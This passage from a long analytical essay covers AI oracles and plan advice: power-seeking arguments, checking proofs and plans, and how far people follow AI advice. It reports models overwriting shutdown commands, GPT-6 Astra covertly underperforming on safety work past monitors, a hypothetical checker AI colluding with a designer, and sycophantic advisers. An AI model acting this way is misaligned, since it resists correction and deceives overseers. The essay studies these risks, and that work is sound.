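The assumptions are strong, however. The policies have to be optimal, the agent has to see the state of its world, and the result about shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over the very long run. "Most" also gives every shuffle equal weight, although people don't choose goals that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also suggest that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but this is a conjecture.

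Thorstad shows that the result depends heavily on how the analyst counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering it. In the pie shop, an analyst could divide "closed" into 100 states with different-coloured shutters. Closing would then be best in 100 out of 109 cases, or 92%, although nothing about the shop had changed. If a sensible agent would ignore the shutters, the original count isn't a reliable guide to its behaviour either.

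Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. Gallow found that the agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires and choices that give it more options later. Gallow found no such tendency towards anything else on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly. In the shop, all three extra steps leave less to chance. But if buying up the flour means signing a long contract, it also leaves the owner with fewer options later, so two of the tendencies conflict.

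Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful for most goals but finds that this idea often predicts little about behaviour. For a pie shop, a second oven and a delivery van each make some things possible that the other doesn't, so neither clearly gives the owner more power unless we know what the owner wants. The idea predicts behaviour better when near-absolute power is within reach, so it is more relevant to an oracle that advises a government than to one that advises a pie shop.

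### Modest aims and crossed-out steps

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short result that helps test the objection that modest aims don't need such steps. Adding options can never reduce the best achievable outcome if the additions cost nothing and the old options keep their value. But real resources take time and money to acquire, and taking them may provoke a reaction.

Suppose the three extra steps in the table cost £1,000 in total. Over a year, they raise the chance of earning £16,640 by 39 percentage points, which is worth about £6,500 if failure earns nothing. If the owner wants a good profit for only one week, and the risks fall evenly across the year, the plain plan has a 98.3% chance of success. The extra steps would raise this to 99.6%, a gain worth about £4.

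The reply is therefore right when the oracle weighs a plan's downsides. But if the oracle ranks plans only by their chance of success, 99.6% still beats 98.3%, and the owner who wants one good week receives the plan that weakens the veto. A difference that small could also be a forecasting error, since the option that looks best tends to be overrated. Developers could avoid the problem by having the oracle count downsides, including those for other people, or stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough.

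The owner can also cross out any step they dislike, provided they recognise what it does. Deleting the change to the partnership agreement leaves a plan with a 64% chance of success. Forbidding the step in advance is less reliable, because if the owner bans changes to the agreement and asks again, the oracle will look for the next best way around the veto, perhaps by having the owner act while the partner is on holiday.

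An experiment with pricing models suggests that forbidding a behaviour can backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that models told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, above the competitive level, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. When the models were also told to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90, although profits fell. The fall in profits suggests that the higher price was more likely a mistake than a deliberate strategy. These models also set prices themselves rather than advising a person.

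### What AI advisers recommend to people

Most experiments on power-seeking don't test the advice models give. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, explains that researchers often measure whether a model evades human control. In one such test, models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command while working on maths problems. A model could pass every test of this kind and still recommend that the pie-shop owner weaken the partner's veto. *PowerBench* (2026) comes closer to testing advice because it measures how much models help users who want to shift power, but those users have asked for the help.

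The closest evidence on whether advisers promote AI comes from *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus gave 11 models 100 prompts that each asked for five ranked recommendations about investments, studies, careers or start-ups. None of the prompts mentioned AI, but AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

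Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias. To test for bias, they compared the models' salary estimates with official US records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, while the AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

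This is good evidence that models overrate AI, but weak evidence for Armstrong's prediction. Advising a student to study machine learning is different from advising them to keep consulting the same chatbot. Enthusiasm about AI in the training data could explain the results even if the models weren't searching for successful plans. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

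The pattern was different for business advice in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), which put seven strategic choices to seven models, with 50 runs for each. The models nearly always preferred distinctive products over low prices, long-term over short-term thinking, and using AI to assist workers over using it to replace them. In more than 15,000 further trials with one model, changes to the prompt reduced its preferences for distinctive products and for using AI to assist workers by less than 2%.

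Romasanta and colleagues think the models repeat whatever is fashionable in business writing, and that this also leads them to recommend collaboration. Recommending collaboration is slight evidence against a general tendency to recommend taking control. The preference for assisting workers is harder to interpret, because it keeps both the people and the AI in use.

In personal advice, models lean towards the person's own development. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested three models on everyday dilemmas. All three ranked "Benevolence & Connection" last among the values behind their choices and preferred "Exploration & Growth" to it. The advice may also change what people want. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared people who discussed a dilemma with a language model with people who only read AI-written points about it. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities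 towards their own interests, including getting ahead of others. Someone affected this way might start asking for power, which would then be part of the operator's aim rather than a subgoal added by the plan.

### An experiment on complete plans

None of these studies counted the unrequested steps in complete plans, so the direct evidence is thin. An experiment could count them fairly cheaply. Researchers would write several hundred requests for plans, with aims ranging from one good week for a shop to control of a national market. In half of the requests, somebody other than the user would have the power to stop the plan. Human consultants would write plans for the same requests for comparison.

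Raters who didn't know who wrote each plan would mark any step that gained more resources than the aim needed, made the plan harder to stop or increased the use of the AI. They would also judge whether the step helped with the stated aim. A model that recommends using AI more even when that doesn't help with the aim probably learned the habit from its training data. Recommending it only when it helps is what the convergence argument predicts.

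The most important comparison would be between a model's first answer and the best of 1,000 answers ranked by predicted success. If Bensinger and Armstrong are right, the marked steps should become more common as the search grows and the aims become more ambitious, and steps that weaken a veto should appear mainly when somebody has one. If the rate stays close to the human consultants' rate throughout, the models are probably imitating ordinary plans. Researchers would need about 700 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 10% of the human plans and 15% of the models' plans weakened somebody's veto.

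## Whether people can check what they are asked to carry out

The pie-shop owner can cross out a step that would weaken the partner's veto only if the owner can recognize that effect. How much an operator can check before acting depends on the kind of answer. A computer can check a mathematical proof easily and completely, while a new protein has to be tested in a laboratory. Much of what matters about a ten-year strategy or a very large program becomes clear only after people have committed to it.

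### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for some 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and a person reading day and night would need roughly 700 years to read them all.

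Nobody has to read the 166-page proof to check it, because OpenAI also produced a version in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Writing and checking that version took 17 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would once have needed 132,800 hours. This assumes 40 hours for a page of an undergraduate textbook and 20 times as long for a page of research, or 800 hours for each of the 166 pages. Scientific American reported that the Lean check all but guarantees that the result is correct.

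The guarantee covers only the theorem as written in Lean, so a person still has to judge whether that statement is what people wanted to know. The official prize problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof is valid, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the news that a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

The gap can be much wider. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) describes a Lean library about possible blowups in the same equations. The whole library passes the check with no unproved step, but by the paper's own account it contains no Navier–Stokes object. Its theorems are about sequences of numbers and functions of time, and the equations enter only through assumptions the reader has to accept.

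A checked proof can also differ from the explanation that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written paper with its Lean version. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean version requires five and is derived differently. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

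They also gave a version of GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could have continued to believe that the wrong factorization was correct.

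Cook suggests using the same methods outside mathematics, for example to show that a set of security policies does its job or that an automated contract never exceeds a certain liability. A pie-shop owner could ask for a pricing program with a proof that the price always stays between £1 and £4. A program that charges £4 every week would meet that requirement, but before the rival opens it would make £240 a week when £320 was possible. A proof checker could not detect that the owner forgot to ask for profit.

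### Proteins that somebody has to make

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that answers a request for a cancer cure with a DNA sequence. People who asked why it would work could not check even that the resulting protein would fold into the predicted shape, so they would have to trust the answer.

They could, however, make the protein and test it. OpenAI did something like this in November 2026, as described in its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on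 RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%.

An 11% success rate is quite useful in a laboratory, where people can test many designs without having to understand why any of them works. If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 26 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, and the failures waste little more than time and materials. The same rate would be very poor for a plan that people could try only once.

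But the laboratory tested only binding. Finding out whether a protein treats a disease or harms the patient takes further trials, which are slower and more dangerous. A trial also means carrying out part of the answer, so it protects people only if the laboratory can contain the worst thing the protein might do. That is fairly easy when the likely failure is a protein that does nothing. If the designer might be hostile, as Yudkowsky feared, making the molecule could itself be the dangerous step.

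### Plans with only one run

Nobody can try out a ten-year plan to win a national market before adopting it. A firm can test individual steps, but the later steps depend on how rivals, customers and officials react to the earlier ones. By the time the results come in, the firm has spent the money and signed the contracts.

Even hindsight may not help much. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). A hundred workers each do one part of an expensive project that works only if every part is right, and the project fails. Suppose each part has a 99% chance of being right. The project then succeeds 37% of the time, and when it fails, the chance that any particular worker was at fault is below 2%, so the firm has almost no idea which part went wrong.

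People can run a large program before relying on it, but this checks only the inputs they try. A pricing program that reads the last ten weeks of sales, with between 0 and 400 pies sold each week, could receive about 10²⁶ different histories, and each test covers one. Testing is good at finding mistakes that show up often but bad at finding code that behaves differently after a certain date. A proof could cover every case, but Wentworth points out that specifying exactly what one wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code.

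The remaining option is to read the code, but people miss a lot. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let most of the dangerous commands through, even though they judged only one command at a time. A flaw in a large program may be spread over several files that each look harmless. If reviewers like those testers made independent mistakes, it would take about 15 of them to catch as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's classifier did.

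Even expert reviewers who care about the result can miss mistakes, though surely less often than other people. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

Work that is just worse than it should be is even harder to spot. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

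### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky used these difficulties to make a general claim about what he calls pivotal acts, which are steps large enough to end the danger from badly designed AI everywhere. He argued that if people already knew how to take such a step, they wouldn't need an AI to plan it, so the plan must rely on something the AI has worked out about the world and people have not. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to predict everything the plan will do. He concluded that no output of a very capable AI is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world.

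He compared such a plan to an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. No human could have followed the search that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, but people can check the proof with a program that existed before the search began. The argument that people cannot check what they cannot find therefore supports only a narrower claim, about plans that act on the world. Unlike a proof, which only has to be valid, such a plan has to work in a world that nobody has fully described in Lean.

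People in the thirteenth century could have built an air conditioner, if they had the parts, and checked that it cooled the air without understanding how it worked. They would not have known which harms to look for, but neither did the engineers who understood the machine. Chlorofluorocarbons went into cooling equipment around 1930, and scientists took more than forty years to work out that they damage the ozone layer.

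### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought the claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a good computer chip is very hard to design, but a buyer can test its speed by running it.

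How easily the buyer can check an answer depends on what the buyer wants to know. Anyone can check that 20 moves solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube by making them, but it is much harder to find out whether a shorter solution exists. Yudkowsky recalled in his 2012 reply that it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position within 20. Similarly, the pie-shop owner can find out whether a plan earns £320 a week but not whether it was the best plan available.

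In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objected to the general rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. People who think about computing get this intuition from NP, but NP is roughly defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so using it to support the rule is circular. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

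One reply under the post was that nobody has to accept every program. If a program is too complicated to judge, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Another reply was that multiplying two large primes is easy, but a person who receives only the product must factor it to be sure it was made that way. If the sender includes the primes, the check is quick. How hard an answer is to check therefore depends partly on what information comes with it, and the customer can insist on getting that information.

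Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases helps only when the customer has doubts, and a hostile producer looks for something that seems obviously fine but isn't. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that few people would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. His opponent replied that, on those terms, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

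The two sides came closest to a test when they discussed hidden flaws in software. An attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to search everywhere, but a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. Wentworth's opponent had looked at results from a contest for writing harmless-looking C programs that misbehave, and found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth thought the absence of harder examples was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice those. The opponent suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm. That seems the right experiment, because a working attack proves the flaw was there even if nobody followed the reasoning.

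Confirming that there are no flaws is harder than confirming one. When a second AI reports problems in a program one at a time, each repair improves the program, but when the reports stop, people can't tell whether no flaws remain or the AI has failed to find them. Operators about to carry out a plan usually need to know that it has no flaws.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* extends the objection to ordinary shopping. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find an avoidable flaw he hadn't known to look for. Makers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He couldn't even write down a test for which new fridge was best by his own long-term values. A reader reported the opposite experience, that looking closely at popular products mostly reveals clever features.

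Both experiences are believable, but neither settles how well an operator can check an oracle's plan. A slightly noisy fridge does little harm, and most people would still happily buy fridges they couldn't make themselves. Christiano's rule is probably right for most of the work people will hand to AI. It helps least when a single missed flaw would be a disaster, the producer may be hiding something, and the buyer doesn't know what to look for.

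### Small steps, second answers and explanations

An operator who can't check a whole plan can carry it out in small steps that are easy to reverse. The shop's weekly ten-pence price changes work like this. The method fails when the damage arrives late. Suppose the shop charges £3, sells 160 pies a week and switches to a filling that costs 20p less per pie. Profit rises by £32 a week, and every weekly check looks good. After two months, a tenth of the customers have tired of the new filling and leave for good. Returning to the old filling doesn't win them back, and the shop now makes £32 a week less than it did at the start. Other steps, such as publishing a secret or signing a long lease, can't be split into reversible parts.

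The operator could also ask a second oracle the same question. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But suppose 5% of questions mislead both, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken textbook. If each is still wrong 10% of the time overall, both will be wrong on about 5.3% of questions. Agreement between models from the same company, or trained on the same text, is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

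*AGI Ruin* adds the danger that the AI checking a design might bargain with the AI that produced it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking designs from one that secretly wants staples. The designer could offer the checker half of the universe in return for approval. This would require machines that can verify each other's commitments, a far more demanding scenario than a wrong textbook. The danger is smaller if the checker only points out flaws that people then confirm for themselves, though it could still withhold the worst one.

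Explanations help when they let the operator test something. For example, a shop owner who is told that "customers on this street care about price" can check by asking a few of them. But an explanation can differ from what makes the plan work, just as OpenAI's written proof differed in places from its Lean version. An operator who finds such an explanation convincing has checked an argument that the plan doesn't depend on. Developers make this more likely when they reward explanations for persuading people.

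### What a checkable plan looks like

Suppose the pie shop charges £3 before the rival opens, and the owner wants a busier shop without giving up much profit. A checkable answer might read as follows.

- Charge £2.80 for four weeks, and change nothing else.
- Expect about 176 pies a week, up from 160, and a profit of about £317, down from £320.
- Go back to £3 if sales fall below 165 in any week.
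- Sign no contracts and make no promises to customers about future prices.

The owner can understand every step, and the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. The plan also defines failure in advance, so nobody can explain away a bad week. Even if the owner baked 176 pies and nobody came, the week would cost less than £500 compared with an ordinary one, and the owner can return to the old price in a minute. For a larger plan, the operator would also want a list of its assumptions and some way for an outsider to test each one.

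A plan like this takes more work to write and leaves out many good ideas, such as spending three years building a reputation for the best pies in town. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the scarce part of such work, so firms will be tempted to accept plans that lack these features. An owner who insists on these features also has to look at the sales figures every week, and people don't always check even when they can.

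A pie shop can do without the ideas that are left out. Yudkowsky claims that when the aim is to make the world safe from dangerous AI, every plan that would be enough is among those left out. Christiano replies that no single plan has to be enough. He expects AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating risks convincingly. People could check many of these one at a time, though they would still have to judge whether the contributions would be enough together.

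## How far people follow the answers they get

A plan that is easy to check protects the pie-shop owner only if the owner checks it and is willing to refuse it. An operator who does this filters the AI's answers, stopping some and changing others. The warehouse manager who loads every program unread only passes the answers along. Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments to find out whether most people act more like such an owner or like the manager.

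### Measuring what gets through

To measure how far people follow an AI's advice, it is better to give similar people different advice and see how much their decisions differ. Asking people whether they did what the AI advised isn't enough, because they may have been planning to do it anyway.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, with a small cash bonus that depended on how the portfolio did in a simulation. They then saw either a risky or a cautious AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice.

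Pass-through is the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final decisions. For a single number, such as a price, it is

pass-through = (average decision after advice A − average decision after advice B) / (A − B)

Suppose an oracle recommends a price of £3 to one group of shop owners and £2 to a similar group. If the first group charges £2.70 on average and the second £2.33, the £1 difference in advice has led to a 37p difference in price, so pass-through is 37%. Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to all eleven products together and also got about 37%, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 43%.

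Few people matched that average. About a fifth of the participants didn't change their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

Keeping the original portfolio was sometimes poor judgement. After the task, 27% of participants said theirs had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%.

### What people say they did

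Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults and had most of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people said they had followed its advice.

A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies instead, and 59.5% of them also said they had followed its advice. Some people may say yes to such a question whatever they did, and others may have been given very easy suggestions. The 16-point difference between the groups is probably more informative than the 75.6%, though it still relies on people's own reports.

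People followed serious advice nearly as often as trivial advice. More than 60% said they had followed advice that a language model rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming to act on. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. That effect is small, but a commercial chatbot may have far more information about its users after a year of conversations.

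Following the advice didn't make people any better off than the control group, who had discussed hobbies instead of a personal problem. The advised group felt slightly worse right after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. The study filtered out harmful answers before anyone saw them, so it doesn't show how people would have responded to dangerous advice.

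### When the adviser agrees with the person

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and had to decide in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody.

Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The amount people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave afterwards.

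The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same thing. When they named an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it moved towards what the user already wanted, and 87% of the AI advisers endorsed the user's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. An experiment can't detect much influence from advice that hardly differs from what people would have done anyway, so this one doesn't show that people like AI advice but ignore it.

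People seem to respond to advice that is both tempting and wrong. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) gave some of their 1,572 participants advice before a task in which they could earn money by lying. AI advice that encouraged dishonesty increased lying as much as similar human advice did, even when people knew it came from an AI. Perhaps the advice gave them an excuse to take money they already wanted.

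### Advice with and without reasons

An operator who filters answers should care about the reasons for them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether people do, using a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. The 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, and then judged whether pushing him was right. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

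| Adviser | Argument included | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

If everyone had followed the advice, the difference would have been 100 points, so the last column measures pass-through. Giving arguments for the advice made no reliable difference. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. The participants didn't actually have to push anyone, though, and the researchers excluded those who couldn't remember the advice, which probably raised the figures.

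The pension experiment had a similar result, though the difference could be chance. Pass-through was 41% with a short rationale and 32% without one. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. These findings are compatible, because a bad argument gives the reader something to object to that a bare recommendation doesn't. Asking an oracle to explain its answers may therefore help an operator reject those with visibly poor explanations, but not those whose explanations merely sound good.

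### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists were studying it in the 1990s, long before today's chatbots.

How far people follow the answers they get is easiest to see when they could work out the right answer themselves. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the pair £1.20.

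Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions of this type in three experiments. People could consult an AI assistant on most questions, but hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer on some of them. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

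People with no assistant got 46% of the questions right. With one available, they got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when it was wrong. Pass-through across all questions was therefore about 40%, close to the figure for pensions, but only because people left the assistant alone nearly half the time. Those who consulted it let most of its answers through. (They may have been the people who were stuck, so the others might not have followed it as readily.)

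Access to the assistant raised people's confidence in their answers by 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. A 30-second time limit made people less accurate but didn't make them follow the assistant more. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback after each question weakened the effect without removing it.

The pension savers may have kept more of their own judgement partly because they had to choose a portfolio before seeing the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the assistant before thinking about the question. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

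### Learning whom to trust

Operators who ask an oracle every week could learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The AI had been right in every earlier conversation with some participants and wrong in every one with the others.

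When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The operator at the pie shop has a fairly good chance of learning when to doubt the oracle, because the takings show each week whether the last answer worked. With advice on pensions, careers or long-term strategy, the results arrive years later, so an operator can use an oracle hundreds of times without learning this.

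People say they would be more careful about letting an AI act than about consulting it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers and then asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act. But these choices were hypothetical. In practice, as users of coding agents gain experience, they tend to let the agents do more without approval.

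### Messages sent as written

The largest study outside the laboratory is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

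Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

One group of conversations closely resembles the loop in the pie shop. Users asked Claude what to say to someone they were interested in, and it wrote complete messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then came back for the next one, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges. They still carried out each step and reported the result, but Claude now framed the situation and chose what to do.

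The researchers found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. These users often regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in about one in 5,500 conversations (0.018%). The true rate is probably higher, because users who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their values, but not when a user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user still believed it. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reward it for taking over the operator's jobs. Sharma and colleagues tested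 one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much.

The study is limited to one company's chatbot, and two of its four authors list that company, Anthropic, as their affiliation. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did next or whether the same person came back the following week.

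### When an operator becomes a channel

We can better judge whether an operator is a channel by how often they follow answers they have good reason to refuse than by their overall pass-through rate. An owner who checks every answer from an excellent oracle and finds nothing wrong will follow all of them, but that doesn't make the owner a channel. The warehouse manager follows every answer, including those there is good reason to refuse. Once they had consulted the assistant, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of its wrong answers and 93% of its correct ones, so their judgement made a difference of only 13 percentage points.

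Some ways of causing harm require the rate to be closer to 100% than others do. Suppose a harmful scheme has ten steps, and an operator decides on each one independently.

| Bad answers followed | Chance that all ten steps go through |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a harmful plan fails when the operator refuses any one step, an operator who follows 80% of bad answers is still a useful safeguard. The operator becomes a mere channel for the AI only at about 99%, when carrying out its answers automatically would rarely change the result. But if any single step can do the damage, an operator who follows 80% of bad answers is already close to useless as a safeguard.

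Partial deference can also add up over time. Suppose an owner thinks £2 is the right price for a pie, the oracle recommends £3 every week, and the owner always moves halfway towards the recommendation, as the typical pension saver did. The resulting price depends on where the owner starts each week.

| Week | Starting from last week's price | Starting from the owner's original £2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.50 | £2.50 |
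| 2 | £2.75 | £2.50 |
| 5 | £2.97 | £2.50 |
| 10 | £3.00 | £2.50 |

The first owner compromises every week but still ends up exactly where the oracle recommended, while the second permanently keeps half of the original judgement. Choi and colleagues gave each person only one recommendation, so their experiment can't show which owner is more typical.

### How supervising wears down the supervisor

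Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which warns about plants that need people only when something goes wrong, suggests that filtering gets worse over time. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work or follows what is going on. The operator of a very reliable machine therefore gets almost no practice for the unusual events in which skill matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who approves an agent's steps all day has less reason to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and gradually loses the habit of doing either.

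They add that training could make the problem worse. A tired supervisor approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the next model will learn to write plans that tired people approve.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The evidence of lost skill is also still limited. Much of it comes from users' own accounts, older kinds of automation or short experiments. Shaw and Nave cite more direct evidence from research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies and became worse at diagnosis without it.

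Skill loss may depend on how people use the advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study of chess players in which some improved with AI feedback and others stagnated, depending on how they engaged with it. To keep supervisors in practice, Mitchell and colleagues propose having users write down their own decision before seeing the machine's, do some of the work without AI, and take enforced breaks.

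### The missing long-term study

Nobody has yet followed a large group of operators for a year to see whether they pass on more of an AI's answers over time. The longer studies measure other things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who talked to a flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family, but the study didn't measure what they did with the advice. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants after a year to look for unhealthy patterns of use.

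An experiment could recruit several hundred owners of small shops and give each a weekly recommendation about a real decision, such as a price or an order. Whenever two options looked equally good, the researchers would choose at random which one to recommend. This would let them measure each week how much the recommendations changed the owners' decisions, without giving anyone bad advice. Half of the owners would write down their own decision before seeing the recommendation. Every three months, all the owners would make some decisions without the AI, and the researchers would compare their results with those of owners who had never used it.

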